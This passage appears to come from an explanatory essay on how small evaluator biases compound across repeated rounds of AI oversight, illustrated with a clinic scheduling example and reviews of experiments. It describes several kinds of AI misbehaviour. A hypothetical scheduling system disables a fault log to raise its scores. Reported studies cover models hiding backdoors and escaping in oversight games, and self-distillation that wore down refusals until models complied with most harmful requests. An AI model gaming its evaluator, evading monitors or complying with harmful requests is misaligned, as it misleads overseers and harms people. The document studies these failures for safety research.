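B = b(s₀) + γb(s₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹b(sₙ₋₁)

Backups add up the evaluator's scores, so they add up b as well, even if every model in the chain copies its target perfectly. B affects the choice between two plans only through the difference between their values of B. The clinic picks the worse plan when this difference favors it and is larger than the better plan's true lead.

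If the manager scores every week 0.05 too high, each year-long plan gains 2.6 and no decision changes. If the manager overrates only the weeks without closures, a plan that never closes a room gains 2.6 and a plan with two closures gains 2.5. That difference of 0.1 can change the choice between plans with nearly equal scores.

A constant bias cancels only if all plans have the same number of steps, as they do in the clinic example, where the year always has 52 weeks. In a task that the agent can finish early, every extra step would add another undeserved 0.05, so the agent would have a reason to delay finishing.

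### Scores that follow changes

Earlier, the manager confused a means with an end by marking a week down because it ended with a worn sterilizer. This can be harmless. Suppose the manager has a private score, Φ, for the condition of the equipment, and marks a week up or down by how much that score changes. The bias in a week that leads from s to s′ is then γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over T weeks, everything in between cancels, and the total is

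γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Let γ be 1, and let Φ be 0 for a serviced sterilizer and −0.3 for a worn one. If the machine wears out in week 5 and the clinic services it in week 20, the manager underrates week 5 by 0.3 and overrates week 20 by 0.3, so the errors cancel in the total. If the manager instead subtracts 0.3 in every week that ends with a worn machine, the 15 deductions underrate the plan by 4.5, and the clinic would service its machines far too often.

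*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed that a bias of the first manager's form leaves the best policy unchanged. The paper studied *reward shaping*, in which designers add extra rewards to guide a learner. In an endless problem with γ below 1, the term for the final situation shrinks to zero. In the clinic's year the term remains, so the manager may misjudge a plan by 0.3 because of the sterilizer's condition in December. This error occurs only once, however long the plan is.

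Ng and colleagues also proved that no other added reward is safe unless the designer knows something about the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) extends this result to designers with some kinds of partial knowledge, such as which situations can follow which. With full knowledge of a task, other changes can be harmless too. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes all the changes that preserve the best policies.

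Jenner and colleagues also proved that any reward function on a finite set of situations splits into a part of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and a remainder. An evaluator's bias splits the same way, and only the remainder can change which policy is best. The average size of an evaluator's errors may therefore be a poor measure of their danger.

### Praise that teaches an agent to loop

Harmful remainders commonly come from biases that reward progress without punishing its reversal. Klassen (2016) gives an example in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on the 1999 result. A bicycle loses 1 point for every move and earns 100 for reaching a goal. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so each trip forward and back earns 1 point. Without discounting, enough of these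 trips earn more than reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for every move back, each trip loses 2 points, as it did before the bonus.

This has happened in practice. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998, quoted by Klassen) rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 meters. Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar problem for a soccer robot whose extra rewards for reaching the ball can add up to more than the reward for scoring.

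Human trainers create such loops without intending to. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, had people teach a simulated robot to cross a grid of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. The trainers pressed one key to reward the robot and another to punish it. A model learned to predict this feedback, and value iteration used the predictions as rewards. Because the software updated the value of every square about 40 times during each move, the robot nearly always followed the best policy for the feedback it had received so far.

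People tend to give more reward than punishment. As a result, 86.6% of the trainers created a *positive circuit*, a loop of moves that earns more reward than punishment. Reaching the goal ended the episode and stopped further reward, so a robot with a long horizon could earn more by staying in the loop than by reaching the goal.

Suppose a trainer gives 1 point for each move toward the goal and takes off only 0.5 for each move away. A robot one move from the goal can earn a final point by finishing, or it can step back and forth forever, which is worth

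(γ − 0.5)/(1 − γ²)

This is 0.39 at γ = 0.7, so the robot finishes, but 24.6 at γ = 0.99, so it never finishes. In Knox and Stone's experiments, robots likewise performed best with low values of γ, and their performance fell steeply as γ approached 1.

This supports training on approval with a short horizon. At γ = 0, the predicted feedback serves directly as a rating of each action, and loops have no effect. Knox and Stone noticed that earlier systems trained on human feedback had also used unusually heavy discounting. The apparent exception used γ = 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for 13% as much as an immediate one.

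Knox and Stone also found a remedy that kept the long horizon. They changed the task so that reaching the goal sent the robot back to the start and training continued. Performance was then generally high for every γ below 1 that they tested. In the example above, going around the whole route earns 1 point per move, or 100 in total at γ = 0.99, more than the 24.6 for stepping back and forth.

With a long horizon, the robot could also learn where the goal was, not just which moves the trainer liked. Knowing the goal's location helps when something blocks the usual route. But the remedy depended on thorough planning, and the mostly positive feedback caused problems again when the software concentrated its updates on squares near the robot. In the clinic, a fixed one-year period prevents harm if the manager is generous to all plans, but it doesn't help if the manager is generous only to certain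 ones.

### Ratings that already look ahead

Positive circuits may arise partly because people rate how good an action is, and training then treats the rating as a reward for that step alone. Whether this causes harm depends on what the rating measures.

Suppose people compare each action with the best one available. The *advantage* of an action is

A(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E V*(s′) − V*(s)

The advantage is zero for the best action and negative for every worse one. With two weeks left, servicing the sterilizer is worth 1.7 and skipping the service is worth 1.5, so their advantages are 0 and −0.2. These ratings already include future value, so a long-horizon learner that treats them as rewards counts it twice. The double counting cancels because the advantage equals the true reward plus the change in a score Φ, with Φ = V*, so the best policy stays the same. Klassen notes that this choice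 of Φ would also make learning easy, because the best achievable total becomes zero in every situation.

If people rate the whole outlook instead, servicing gets 1.7 and skipping gets 1.5. Using these ratings as weekly rewards counts the same future outcomes again each week. A plan could then earn reward by keeping the clinic in a promising situation without ever making use of it. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player at the top of the ladder is close to the key, so a reward for being in a promising position encourages the player to stay there. Ngo's formula for converting approval into reward avoids this by subtracting the best rating available in the next situation.

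Comparisons between pairs of actions, or between clips of the same length, can't determine a constant added to the reward for every step, because the constant changes none of the comparisons. The fitted model might therefore give the best action 0.1 per step instead of 0. This would make no difference over a fixed 52 weeks, but in a task that can end early, it would reward the agent for delay. With −0.1 instead, the agent would have a reason to finish quickly, even if that meant doing the task badly.

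### How a nearly correct score chooses the wrong plan

A bias toward a lasting condition adds more error the longer the system stays in that condition. Suppose the clinic's ventilation needs an overhaul. If the clinic puts it off, a fan fails in the first week, which makes that week 0.5 worse. After a simple repair, the two plans are equally good. But the manager likes to see money left in the maintenance budget, and scores each week 0.02 too high until the overhaul is paid for.

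Over n weeks, putting off the overhaul looks better than doing it by

0.02n − 0.5

Up to 24 weeks this is negative, and the chain of backups recommends the overhaul. At 25 weeks the plans look equally good, and from 26 weeks onward the chain recommends the worse plan. Over the full year the worse plan appears to lead by 0.54, although no weekly score is wrong by more than 0.02. Developers who checked the chain's advice at every horizon up to 24 weeks would find nothing wrong with it.

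The table shows how much three different errors, none larger than 0.02 in any week, would favor putting off the overhaul:

| The manager's error | After 1 week | After 26 weeks | After 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every week scored 0.02 too high under both plans | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first week without the overhaul scored 0.02 too high | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Every week with the overhaul unpaid scored 0.02 too high | 0.02 | 0.52 | 1.04 |

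The *action gap* is the difference in true value between the best action and the second-best. A bias doesn't change the decision as long as it favors the second-best action by less than this gap. Overrating the worn sterilizer did no damage because the extra 0.1 was smaller than the gap of 0.2. For the overhaul, the gap is 0.5 and the bias grows by 0.02 a week, so the decision stays correct for 0.5/0.02 = 25 weeks.

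The true gap between two plans can also grow with the horizon. If the overhaul also saved the clinic 0.01 a week, the bias would exceed that saving by only 0.01 a week, and the wrong plan would not win until week 51. If it saved 0.03 a week, the right plan would win at every horizon. Extending the horizon is therefore fairly safe when a decision's true benefits keep arriving, but riskier when a small recurring bias is weighed against a one-time cost.

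Discounting limits the total bias but gives later weeks less weight. With γ = 0.98, the bias adds up to at most 0.02/(1 − 0.98) = 1, and the wrong plan wins after 35 weeks instead of 26. With γ = 0.95, the limit is 0.4, so the wrong plan never wins, but week 52 counts for only 7% as much as week 1.

One lasting preference of this kind is enough to produce the worst case for a year of backups, as with the two maintenance contractors. Choosing among many plans also makes the clinic more likely to pick one the manager overrates.

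### Averaging the errors of many rounds

Random errors can cancel across rounds if no single round has much influence on the policy. In ordinary value iteration, the policy depends only on the newest estimate. One alternative penalizes each new policy for moving away from the previous one, in proportion to the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

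Let qₖ(s, a) be the estimate in round k of the total reward from taking action a in situation s and acting well afterwards, and let λ be the strength of the penalty. The policy that best balances reward against the penalty chooses actions with probabilities proportional to

πₖ(a | s) · e^(qₖ(s, a)/λ)

Each round multiplies an action's probability by a factor whose exponent is proportional to that round's estimate of the action's value, so the exponents add up. If the first policy chose at random, the policy after many rounds depends on the sum of all the estimates so far, and therefore on their average. An action that one round overrates by chance gains little, because that estimate is averaged with those from all the other rounds.

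For an endless problem, this leads to a bound of the form

loss ≤ 2/(1−γ) × (largest average error) + a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/k

The largest average error is the maximum, over all situations and actions, of the signed error averaged across all k rounds. The standard bound, 2γε/(1−γ)², ignores the signs and has a second factor of 1/(1−γ).

With γ = 0.98 and errors of about 0.01 per round, independent errors typically average about 0.001 over 100 rounds. They therefore contribute around 0.1 to the bound, or somewhat more if there are many situations in which the average could be unusually large. An error of exactly 0.01 in every round still averages 0.01 and contributes 1. That is much better than the standard bound of 49, but more rounds will not reduce it.

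The method therefore usefully separates the two kinds of error, but it needs new accidental errors in each round to average out. If the manager scores 500 weeks once and every round trains on those scores, the same accidental errors recur each time. The method also suits problems where every round estimates the same long-run values. In the clinic's year, round 10 estimates ten-week totals and round 50 estimates fifty-week totals, so averaging them would mix different horizons.

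### When checking makes people more confident in wrong answers

The manager's budget bias is a made-up example, but experiments have found a lasting bias in people who oversee AI systems. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could improve on the answers of a model they knew was usually but not always right. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and trust information that supports one's existing beliefs.

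In the first of two studies, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. They gave a first answer, discussed the question with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and answered again. The questions were chosen so that the model, when asked directly, was right on three of each person's four.

Participants were right 55% of the time at first and 71% after the discussion, but they would have been right 75% of the time if they had always deferred to the model. Half of them also read arguments for both answers before the discussion. This did not clearly improve accuracy overall, but in an exploratory analysis it helped when the model was wrong. That result is weaker evidence because the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance.

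In the second study, 106 freelancers each worked on 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. One group also received a list of questions that GPT-4 suggested investigating. That group was right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without the list.

In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answers, even when the answers were wrong. Participants already knew the model's answer before their research began, so the increase didn't come from learning what a fairly reliable model had answered, which would have been a reasonable basis for more trust. The research should also have exposed some of the model's mistakes. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's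 claims. The pattern persisted among participants who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer.

Ten further people did the research without seeing any answer from the model. They too were right 73% of the time on average, but their scores varied much more:

| Group | Average accuracy | Standard deviation of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the model's answer | 74% | 4 points |
| Saw the answer and suggested questions | 73% | 6 points |
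| Saw no answer | 73% | 12 points |

Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the model's answers. Ten people are too few to show that working alone is better, and two others scored only 50% and 58%. The standard deviation of 4 points in the first row is more informative. Chance alone would produce about 6 points if each person had an independent 74% chance of being right on each of 48 questions. The narrower spread suggests that many of them got the same questions wrong, as people would if they followed the same model.

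In a chain of oversight, the evaluator usually knows the current model's estimate. If the model overrates a schedule, a manager who sees its estimate before scoring the week may add to the error instead of correcting it, and extra time to check may not help. The manager's bias then lasts as long as the model's error does. Asking for the manager's score before showing the model's estimate would avoid some of this, but in iterated amplification, people can't do their part without the model's answers.

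Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. They suspect that on factual questions, many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This works as long as people know things the model doesn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. The researchers caution that their own negative results apply only to the simple methods they tested and are weak evidence about scalable oversight in general.

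### Correcting for what the evaluator believed

If developers knew what evaluators wrongly believed, they could account for it when learning from the feedback, as Lang and Forré (2025) propose in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. In the experiment with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball, evaluators gave good ratings because they believed the hand had grasped it. Ordinary training credits those ratings to what the hand did, whereas Lang and Forré would credit them to grasping, which the evaluators thought they were rewarding.

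They describe behavior by a list of features that matter to the evaluator. Let fᵢ be how strongly feature i is really present, f̂ᵢ how strongly the evaluator believes it to be present, and wᵢ how much the evaluator values it. Then

feedback = w₁f̂₁ + w₂f̂₂ + …

true value = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

If developers know the beliefs f̂ᵢ, they can work out the values wᵢ from enough feedback and then apply them to what really happened.

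In the clinic, let the features be the share of appointments kept and the number of minor faults. The manager gives 1.0 to a week believed to have all its appointments kept and no faults, and 0.9 if the manager believes there was one fault, so w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −0.1. If the scheduling system disables the fault log, a week with one fault gets 1.0 because the manager believes there were none. Ordinary training would assign such weeks a value of 1.0, whereas training with a correct model of the manager's beliefs would assign them 0.9. The system would then no longer gain 5.1 points over 51 weeks from disabling the log.

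This works only if the feedback contains enough information. If the log had been disabled from the start, the manager would never have believed that a fault occurred, and no number of scores would reveal w₂. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the feature combinations the evaluator believes in, across all observations, are varied enough to cover every combination that can actually occur. Feedback on a few weeks with an accurate log could be more informative than feedback on many weeks without one.

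Nobody has a complete list of the features in a person's mind, so Lang and Forré also ask when an inexact model is enough. It is enough if the model can represent every set of values and every pattern of feedback that the true account of the person's beliefs allows, and if no ambiguity remains within the model. They suggest that the internal representations of large AI models might supply such features, because researchers can already translate some of these representations into concepts people understand. The work is theoretical, and they have not tested it with evaluators.

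RLHS shows people simulated consequences before they give a rating, whereas this proposal leaves their view unchanged and reinterprets the rating. Both methods need the person's values to be right. The manager who likes unspent money knows that the overhaul is unpaid, so there is no false belief to correct, and the extra 0.02 a week would pass into the estimated values. To handle confirmation bias, the belief model would also have to predict how the AI system's answer changes the evaluator's beliefs.

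### Two routes to the same situation

Comparing short plans can reveal whether a bias cancels or grows. Jenner and colleagues take two paths of two steps each, with the same starting and ending situations, and subtract one path's total reward from the other's. They call the result the *curl*, after a similar quantity in physics. A reward made up only of changes in a score Φ has the same total on both paths, so its curl is zero. A constant reward also has zero curl.

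To apply this to an evaluator, the clinic would compare the difference between the manager's scores for two fortnights with the true difference. It overhauls the ventilation in the first week of one fortnight and in the second week of the other. Both fortnights start with the overhaul unpaid and end with it paid. Suppose records of breakdowns, costs and canceled appointments show that the two were equally good. A manager who marks weeks up or down for changes in the equipment gives both the same total. The manager who likes unspent money gives the fortnight with the later overhaul 0.02 more, and this is the error that would grow over a year.

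A difference of 0.02 is hard to detect if single scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between two fortnights then has a standard deviation of 0.2, so a standard error of 0.01 requires 400 pairs. Longer paths make the bias easier to detect. If the clinic compares an overhaul in week 1 with one in week 26, the bias adds up to 0.5 while the standard deviation rises to only about 0.72, so nine pairs are enough for a standard error of 0.24. But someone then has to establish the true value of whole half-years, which is the difficulty extended oversight was meant to avoid.

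Similar experiments with people are still needed for more complex forms of oversight. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists systematic human error as an open problem and calls for studies of how small perturbations affect oversight protocols in practice. For iterated amplification, one could have people split the same question about a year's plan twice, once into a part for each machine and once into a part for each month. If the totals differ, at least one answer is wrong, but matching totals are weaker evidence that the answers are right, since both could contain the same mistake.

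The test also requires that different choices can later lead to the same situation. Jenner and colleagues prove that a reward with zero curl everywhere is harmless if any two steps from the same situation can lead to a common situation one step later. A delayed overhaul meets this condition because the clinic can still do it the following week. An infected patient may never recover, so the clinic may never reach the situation it would have been in without the infection. When harm is irreversible, a bias can pass every such comparison and still lead to the wrong decision.

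## What repeated rounds do to errors in experiments

People who agree on what kind of mistakes an evaluator makes can still disagree about whether those mistakes grow from round to round. With L as the factor by which a round multiplies the error it inherits, errors grow linearly at L = 1, level off below 1 and grow exponentially above 1. In principle, errors measured after three successive rounds are enough to tell which pattern holds:

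L = [e(3) − e(2)] / [e(2) − e(1)]

If the errors in three successive rounds are 0.0100, 0.0200 and 0.0300, both increases are the same size and L = 1. With errors of 0.0100, 0.0220 and 0.0364, the second increase is 1.2 times the first, so L = 1.2. To measure L, an experiment therefore needs at least three rounds and a known right answer in each. The experiments closest to extended oversight seldom have both, and nearly all of them replace the human evaluator with a program or another model.

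### Amplification without people

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five kinds of puzzle with exact answers. In one, the model X was given a rule that sends each of up to 64 items to another item, and had to compute where an item ends up after as many as 63 applications. A program took the place of the human expert. To apply the rule 32 times, the program queried X for the result of 16 applications, then queried it again for the result of 16 more, starting from the first answer.

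Training ran continuously instead of in separate rounds, so levels of depth within a question take the place of rounds here. The longest questions had five levels. Each level depends on two correct replies from the level below, so errors can grow as they do when a chain doubles its horizon. After five levels the error can be up to 31ε, or about 3% for ε = 0.1%. The observed accuracy dropped slightly from level to level, and X learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on correct answers. X needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question.

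The conditions were favorable because the program split every question correctly and received the right answer whenever it looked up a basic fact. In some tasks it could also reject replies that contradicted each other. The experiment therefore tests the model's copying error and includes no human error.

### Summaries of summaries

Three years later, OpenAI replaced the program with people. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to summarize whole books. Software cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarized the passages, then summarized groups of these summaries, and continued until one summary was left, usually three levels above the passages. At the different levels, people wrote sample summaries and chose between the model's attempts.

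For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books and rated summaries of it from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored a 6 and more than 15% scored a 5, but on average they were much worse than summaries written by people. Whole-book summaries also scored significantly lower than the summaries at any single step, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating across levels.

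Raters compared each higher-level summary with the summaries below it, not with the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand for a dance, and the model mistook this for a marriage proposal. A summary one level up that repeated the mistake would be faithful to its input, so the rater would have no reason to mark it down.

This difference in what the raters compared also makes it hard to determine how fast errors grew. Raters held the final summary to a stricter standard than the intermediate ones, so scores would have dropped somewhat even if no error had grown. The study also mixes all three sources of error (human misjudgment, imperfect copying and new kinds of situation). Each improvement to the model changed the summaries it received as input at higher levels, so those inputs kept differing from its training data. More training on passages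 usually improved the ratings one level up, but training on the whole tree of summaries did no better than training only on one group of passages and the summary directly above them.

### Small models teaching larger ones

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), another OpenAI study, used weak models as stand-ins for human supervisors. A weak model labeled examples, and a stronger model, the student, learned from those labels. The researchers measured how much the student closed the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. If the weak model scores 60% and the strong model trained on correct labels scores 90%, a student that scores 75% has closed half of the gap.

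"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested bootstrapping by replacing one large jump in model size from supervisor to student with three smaller ones, using two models of intermediate size. This clearly helped on chess puzzles, especially for the largest students. It helped a little on language tasks and not at all on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. In all three settings, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if the students copied some mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes.

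The gain from bootstrapping did not reappear in a later test with a different training method. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, worked with five models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Only the smallest learned from correct answers. It then taught larger models by rating each word fragment they wrote, either directly or through a chain of up to four transfers. The table shows the share of test problems that the students solved at their best:

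| Student's size | Taught directly by the smallest model | Taught through intermediate models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 61.4% | 60.4% |
| 7 billion | 72.7% | 70.0–71.3% |
| 14 billion | 77.7% | 76.8% |

The smallest model solved only 39.8% of the problems itself, so all these students far surpassed their original teacher. But the intermediate steps lowered the results slightly each time. A model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to solve 53.0% of the problems, yet it taught the next model slightly worse than the smallest model did. A variant of the method showed the same pattern. The loss does not grow steadily along the chain, perhaps because larger students correct more of the errors they inherit. Bao and colleagues ran each comparison only once, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

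Both studies test copying error, and neither has a human evaluator. Bao and colleagues also found that whenever a student's accuracy began to fall, the teacher's score for it kept rising, so someone watching only the training signal would have missed the decline.

### A lock with thousands of positions

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* directly measured the error in a chain of backups, using a combination lock with between 256 and 4,096 positions. At each one, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The agent loses one point per step until the lock opens, and the discount factor γ is 1, so the true value of a position is minus the number of steps remaining.

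One learner bootstrapped after every step and another after every 64 steps. On the longest lock, the first needed about 4,096 successive bootstraps and the second 64. The researchers compared each estimate with its training target and with the true value. Both learners matched their targets about equally well, but the one-step learner was much further from the truth, and its error increased with distance from the end of the lock. Its performance also fell faster as the locks got longer. Larger networks and slower learning helped little. Outside such tests, developers can compute the mismatch with the target but seldom know the true values.

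The study then used simulated robots and up to a billion recorded steps. Longer bootstrapping steps improved the results on many tasks, while the standard methods often stopped improving however much data they had. No method mastered all four tasks. Some tasks required dividing the policy into subgoals. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) also finds that a policy responds less to information about its goal as the horizon grows. Accumulated value error therefore doesn't always explain a failure at a long horizon. The lock isolates copying error better, because its training data covered all positions evenly and there was no human evaluator.

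When the discount factor γ is below 1, distant errors should fade. *Short-to-Long* (Che, Ivanovic and Pavone, 2026) tested this in Atari games by comparing systems in which some of the networks used smaller discount factors with systems that used 0.99 throughout. In all 64 pairs of runs, the training targets of those networks shifted less over time when the discount factors were smaller. This supports the reasoning behind levelling off. However, these measurements don't show whether the targets were accurate, because they didn't include a comparison with true values.

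### Chains of overseers

In *nested oversight*, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Clymer's chain of simulations has the same structure. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often such a chain would succeed.

They had language models play four games between a guard and an opponent trying to get past it. In one, the opponent hides a backdoor in a program and the guard looks for it. Each model received a rating for each role on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. The guard's chance of winning is

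p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

where E_G is the guard's rating and E_H the opponent's. A guard with an equal rating wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9% of the time. The chain succeeds only if every guard wins, so Engels and colleagues multiplied the chances for all the steps, trying every number of steps from 1 to 20.

More steps make each guard's task easier but give the chain more opportunities to fail. Suppose the final system is 800 points more capable than the first guard, and game ratings rise one for one with capability. The formula then gives these success rates, depending on how many rating points the game favors the guard by when both sides are equally capable:

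| Steps | Guard favored by 800 | Guard favored by 400 | No advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 83% | 25% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 88% | 33% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 78% | 9% | below 0.1% |

Small steps are thus useful only in games that favor the guard, and even there the chain can have too many.

Engels and colleagues calculated the best achievable success rate in their own games when the final system is 400 points more capable than the first guard. It was 51.7% for judging debates, 13.5% for a game of hidden roles, 10.0% for finding backdoors and 9.4% for preventing an AI system's escape in a simulated story. The debate figure is close to the 50% a judge would get by guessing between two answers.

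The models played only single steps. Multiplying the results assumes that the steps are independent and that a guard who has passed one check is fully trustworthy at the next. The true success rate is higher than the product if failures tend to occur together in the same chains, and lower if each check lets through small flaws that weaken the next guard. The study therefore measures how often a model fails as an evaluator in one round, without any human evaluator, and provides little evidence of how an error changes from one step to the next.

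### How harmless feedback wore down refusals

The largest increase over repeated rounds comes from a study whose feedback contained no obvious mistake. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) trained models on their own answers. In *self-distillation*, a model answers a question with a hint, then learns to answer the same way without it. In the recursive version, the updated model becomes the teacher for the next round.

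The researchers used 20 harmful requests that the models initially refused. The hint was a phrase such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". The models learned from one answer at a time, so a single pass through the requests already contained 20 small rounds. Afterwards, the researchers measured how often the models complied with 440 other harmful requests:

| Training | Qwen3 14B | Phi-4 14B |
|---|---|---|
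| None | 31% | 26% |
| Harmful requests, with the hint "Excellent" | 97% | 94% |
| Specially selected harmless requests, with the same hint | 83% | 70% |

These figures are for training on answers that the models wrote with the hint in view. Compliance usually rose less when the models wrote their answers without the hint. The hint "Do not help with my request" caused no increase, and neither did training on randomly chosen harmless requests.

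In a more realistic version, another model played a user who gave positive feedback and had instructions to accept refusals. Qwen3's compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 64%. The study had no human evaluator, and the simulated one did not reward bad behavior, so the error arose in the copying. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the hint slightly changes the first few words of an answer, training makes this change permanent, and the next round adds to it.

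Each update could change the model very little. An increase in compliance from 31% to 97% multiplies the odds of compliance by about 72, but if that increase were spread over 200 updates, for example, each would multiply the odds by only about 1.02. A check after any one round would probably miss so small a change. Tests of mathematics and instruction-following would not have revealed the problem either, because the models' performance on them stayed intact.

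The percentages overstate how long the rise lasts. The researchers reported results from the stage of training at which harmful compliance was highest on a set of validation questions, and excluded models that had begun to produce nonsense. With enough further training, the models broke down, for example by repeating only the hint. The effect was stronger in larger models, at least up to 32 billion parameters, the largest size tested.

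This supports Yudkowsky's objection that slightly inexact copies can drift in a direction nobody intended. It is weaker evidence about chains in which each round adds new human judgments, because the models here learned only from themselves and the same few requests.

### A known bias, passed on once

In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) injected a known bias into an evaluator. One agent wrote four answers to each question, and the evaluator chose one to store as a memory. The evaluator favored long answers in one condition and answers that cited authorities in another. A second agent then used these memories to answer new questions. Liu compared its answers with those of an agent that used memories chosen by an unbiased evaluator.

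The preference for length carried over in an older DeepSeek model, with an effect of 13.18 on Liu's scale, where 0 means no effect. The effect fell to 2.03 when a language model summarized the memories first. It was zero in a newer DeepSeek model and in Claude Sonnet 4.6, although Liu tested Claude only once. The preference for authorities did not carry over in any of 15 controlled runs, although an early exploratory run had suggested it would.

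The injected bias was very strong. An answer one standard deviation longer than average gained a full point on a quality scale that runs from 0 to 1. Newer models ignored even this bias, which is mildly reassuring, but length is an easy feature to recognize and disregard. The evaluator was a program, and the bias passed from one agent to another only once, which is enough to show whether a bias can carry over but not enough to estimate L.

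### How much of a long task to supervise

Supervision that stops early leaves an agent unprepared for what comes later. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, trained a model to imitate a stronger one that carried out tasks by typing commands into a computer. They cut off the examples after different numbers of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and gave each trained agent eight attempts at every test task:

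| Length of examples, in tokens | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 78 | 24 | 10 hours |
| 8,000 | 97 | 25 | 22 hours |
| 12,000 | 111 | 29 | 35 hours |
| 16,000 | 110 | 26 | 51 hours |

Agents trained on the shortest examples tended to give up early. Those trained on the longest kept going longer than they needed to, and their successful runs averaged 12.7 rounds of interaction instead of 10.8.

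Dang and colleagues explain the peak with a two-part bound, in which the best example length balances bias against the difficulty of learning from a limited number of examples. Longer examples reduce the bias, which comes from never seeing the later stages of a task, but they make learning harder because the later stages differ more from one example to the next.

They then trained on short examples first and added only continuations that the resulting model assigned a high probability. With the longest examples, this raised the number of successful attempts from 110 to 126. Using half of the long examples still gave 122 successes and cut training time by 23%. The clinic would have to be careful with this method, because a model trained on ordinary weeks might assign a low probability to a continuation in which every machine has worn out, which is also the kind of case that most needs supervision.

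The study tests what happens in new kinds of situations. It has no human evaluator and no repeated rounds, so it measures what is lost when supervision stops early, not how an error grows.

### Observed and predicted growth

| Study | Repetition | Error tested | Human evaluators | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Up to 5 levels | Copying | No | Slight loss per level |
| Wu and colleagues | Usually 3 levels above the passages | All three sources, mixed | Yes | Errors accumulated at an unknown rate |
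| *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | 3 transfers | Copying | No | Chains helped in chess, little elsewhere |
| Bao and colleagues | Up to 4 transfers | Copying | No | Small loss, no steady growth |
| *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* | Up to about 4,096 bootstraps | Copying | No | Error grew with distance |
| Che and colleagues | Continuous training | Shifts in targets | No | Smaller shifts at lower γ |
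| Engels and colleagues | 1 to 20 steps, calculated | A model evaluator's failures | No | More steps helped only in some games |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Many small updates | Copying | No | Large rise, then breakdown |
| Liu | 1 transfer | A simulated evaluator's bias | No | Carried over in one of three models |
| Dang and colleagues | None | New situations | No | Best at an intermediate length |

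Error in the lock should grow linearly, because γ is 1 and nothing removes old errors. The observed growth with distance is consistent with this, but the experiment compared two learners and did not test whether the growth was linear. In the chains of teachers and students, the loss stayed within three percentage points, which looks more like levelling off. This is only weak evidence that L is below 1, however, because there were at most four transfers and the students differed in size.

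Only the self-distillation experiment shows growth fast enough to suggest an L above 1. The exact pattern is hard to see because compliance is measured as a percentage, which cannot exceed 100. If every round multiplies the odds of compliance by the same factor, compliance accelerates at first and then flattens near the top. An error that levels off at 97% does so because it has almost no room left to grow, not because each round repairs part of it.

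Errors stayed small where each step had a source of correction. The program in the 2018 experiment could look up facts, the larger students had knowledge of their own, and MAKER used a vote to choose each of its million moves. In the lock, every backup included a correct reward, but this did not correct the estimate it inherited. New accurate information in each round is therefore not enough unless it is relevant to the old error. The comparison only suggests this explanation, because the tasks differ in many other ways.

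### The missing experiment

None of these studies tracks a known error in human judgment through several extensions of the horizon. A simulated clinic would make this possible, because running the simulation would reveal the true result of any schedule. People would first score single weeks, and a model would learn to predict their scores. In each later round, people would see the previous model's estimate for the weeks ahead and judge a period one week longer, and a new model would learn to predict those judgments.

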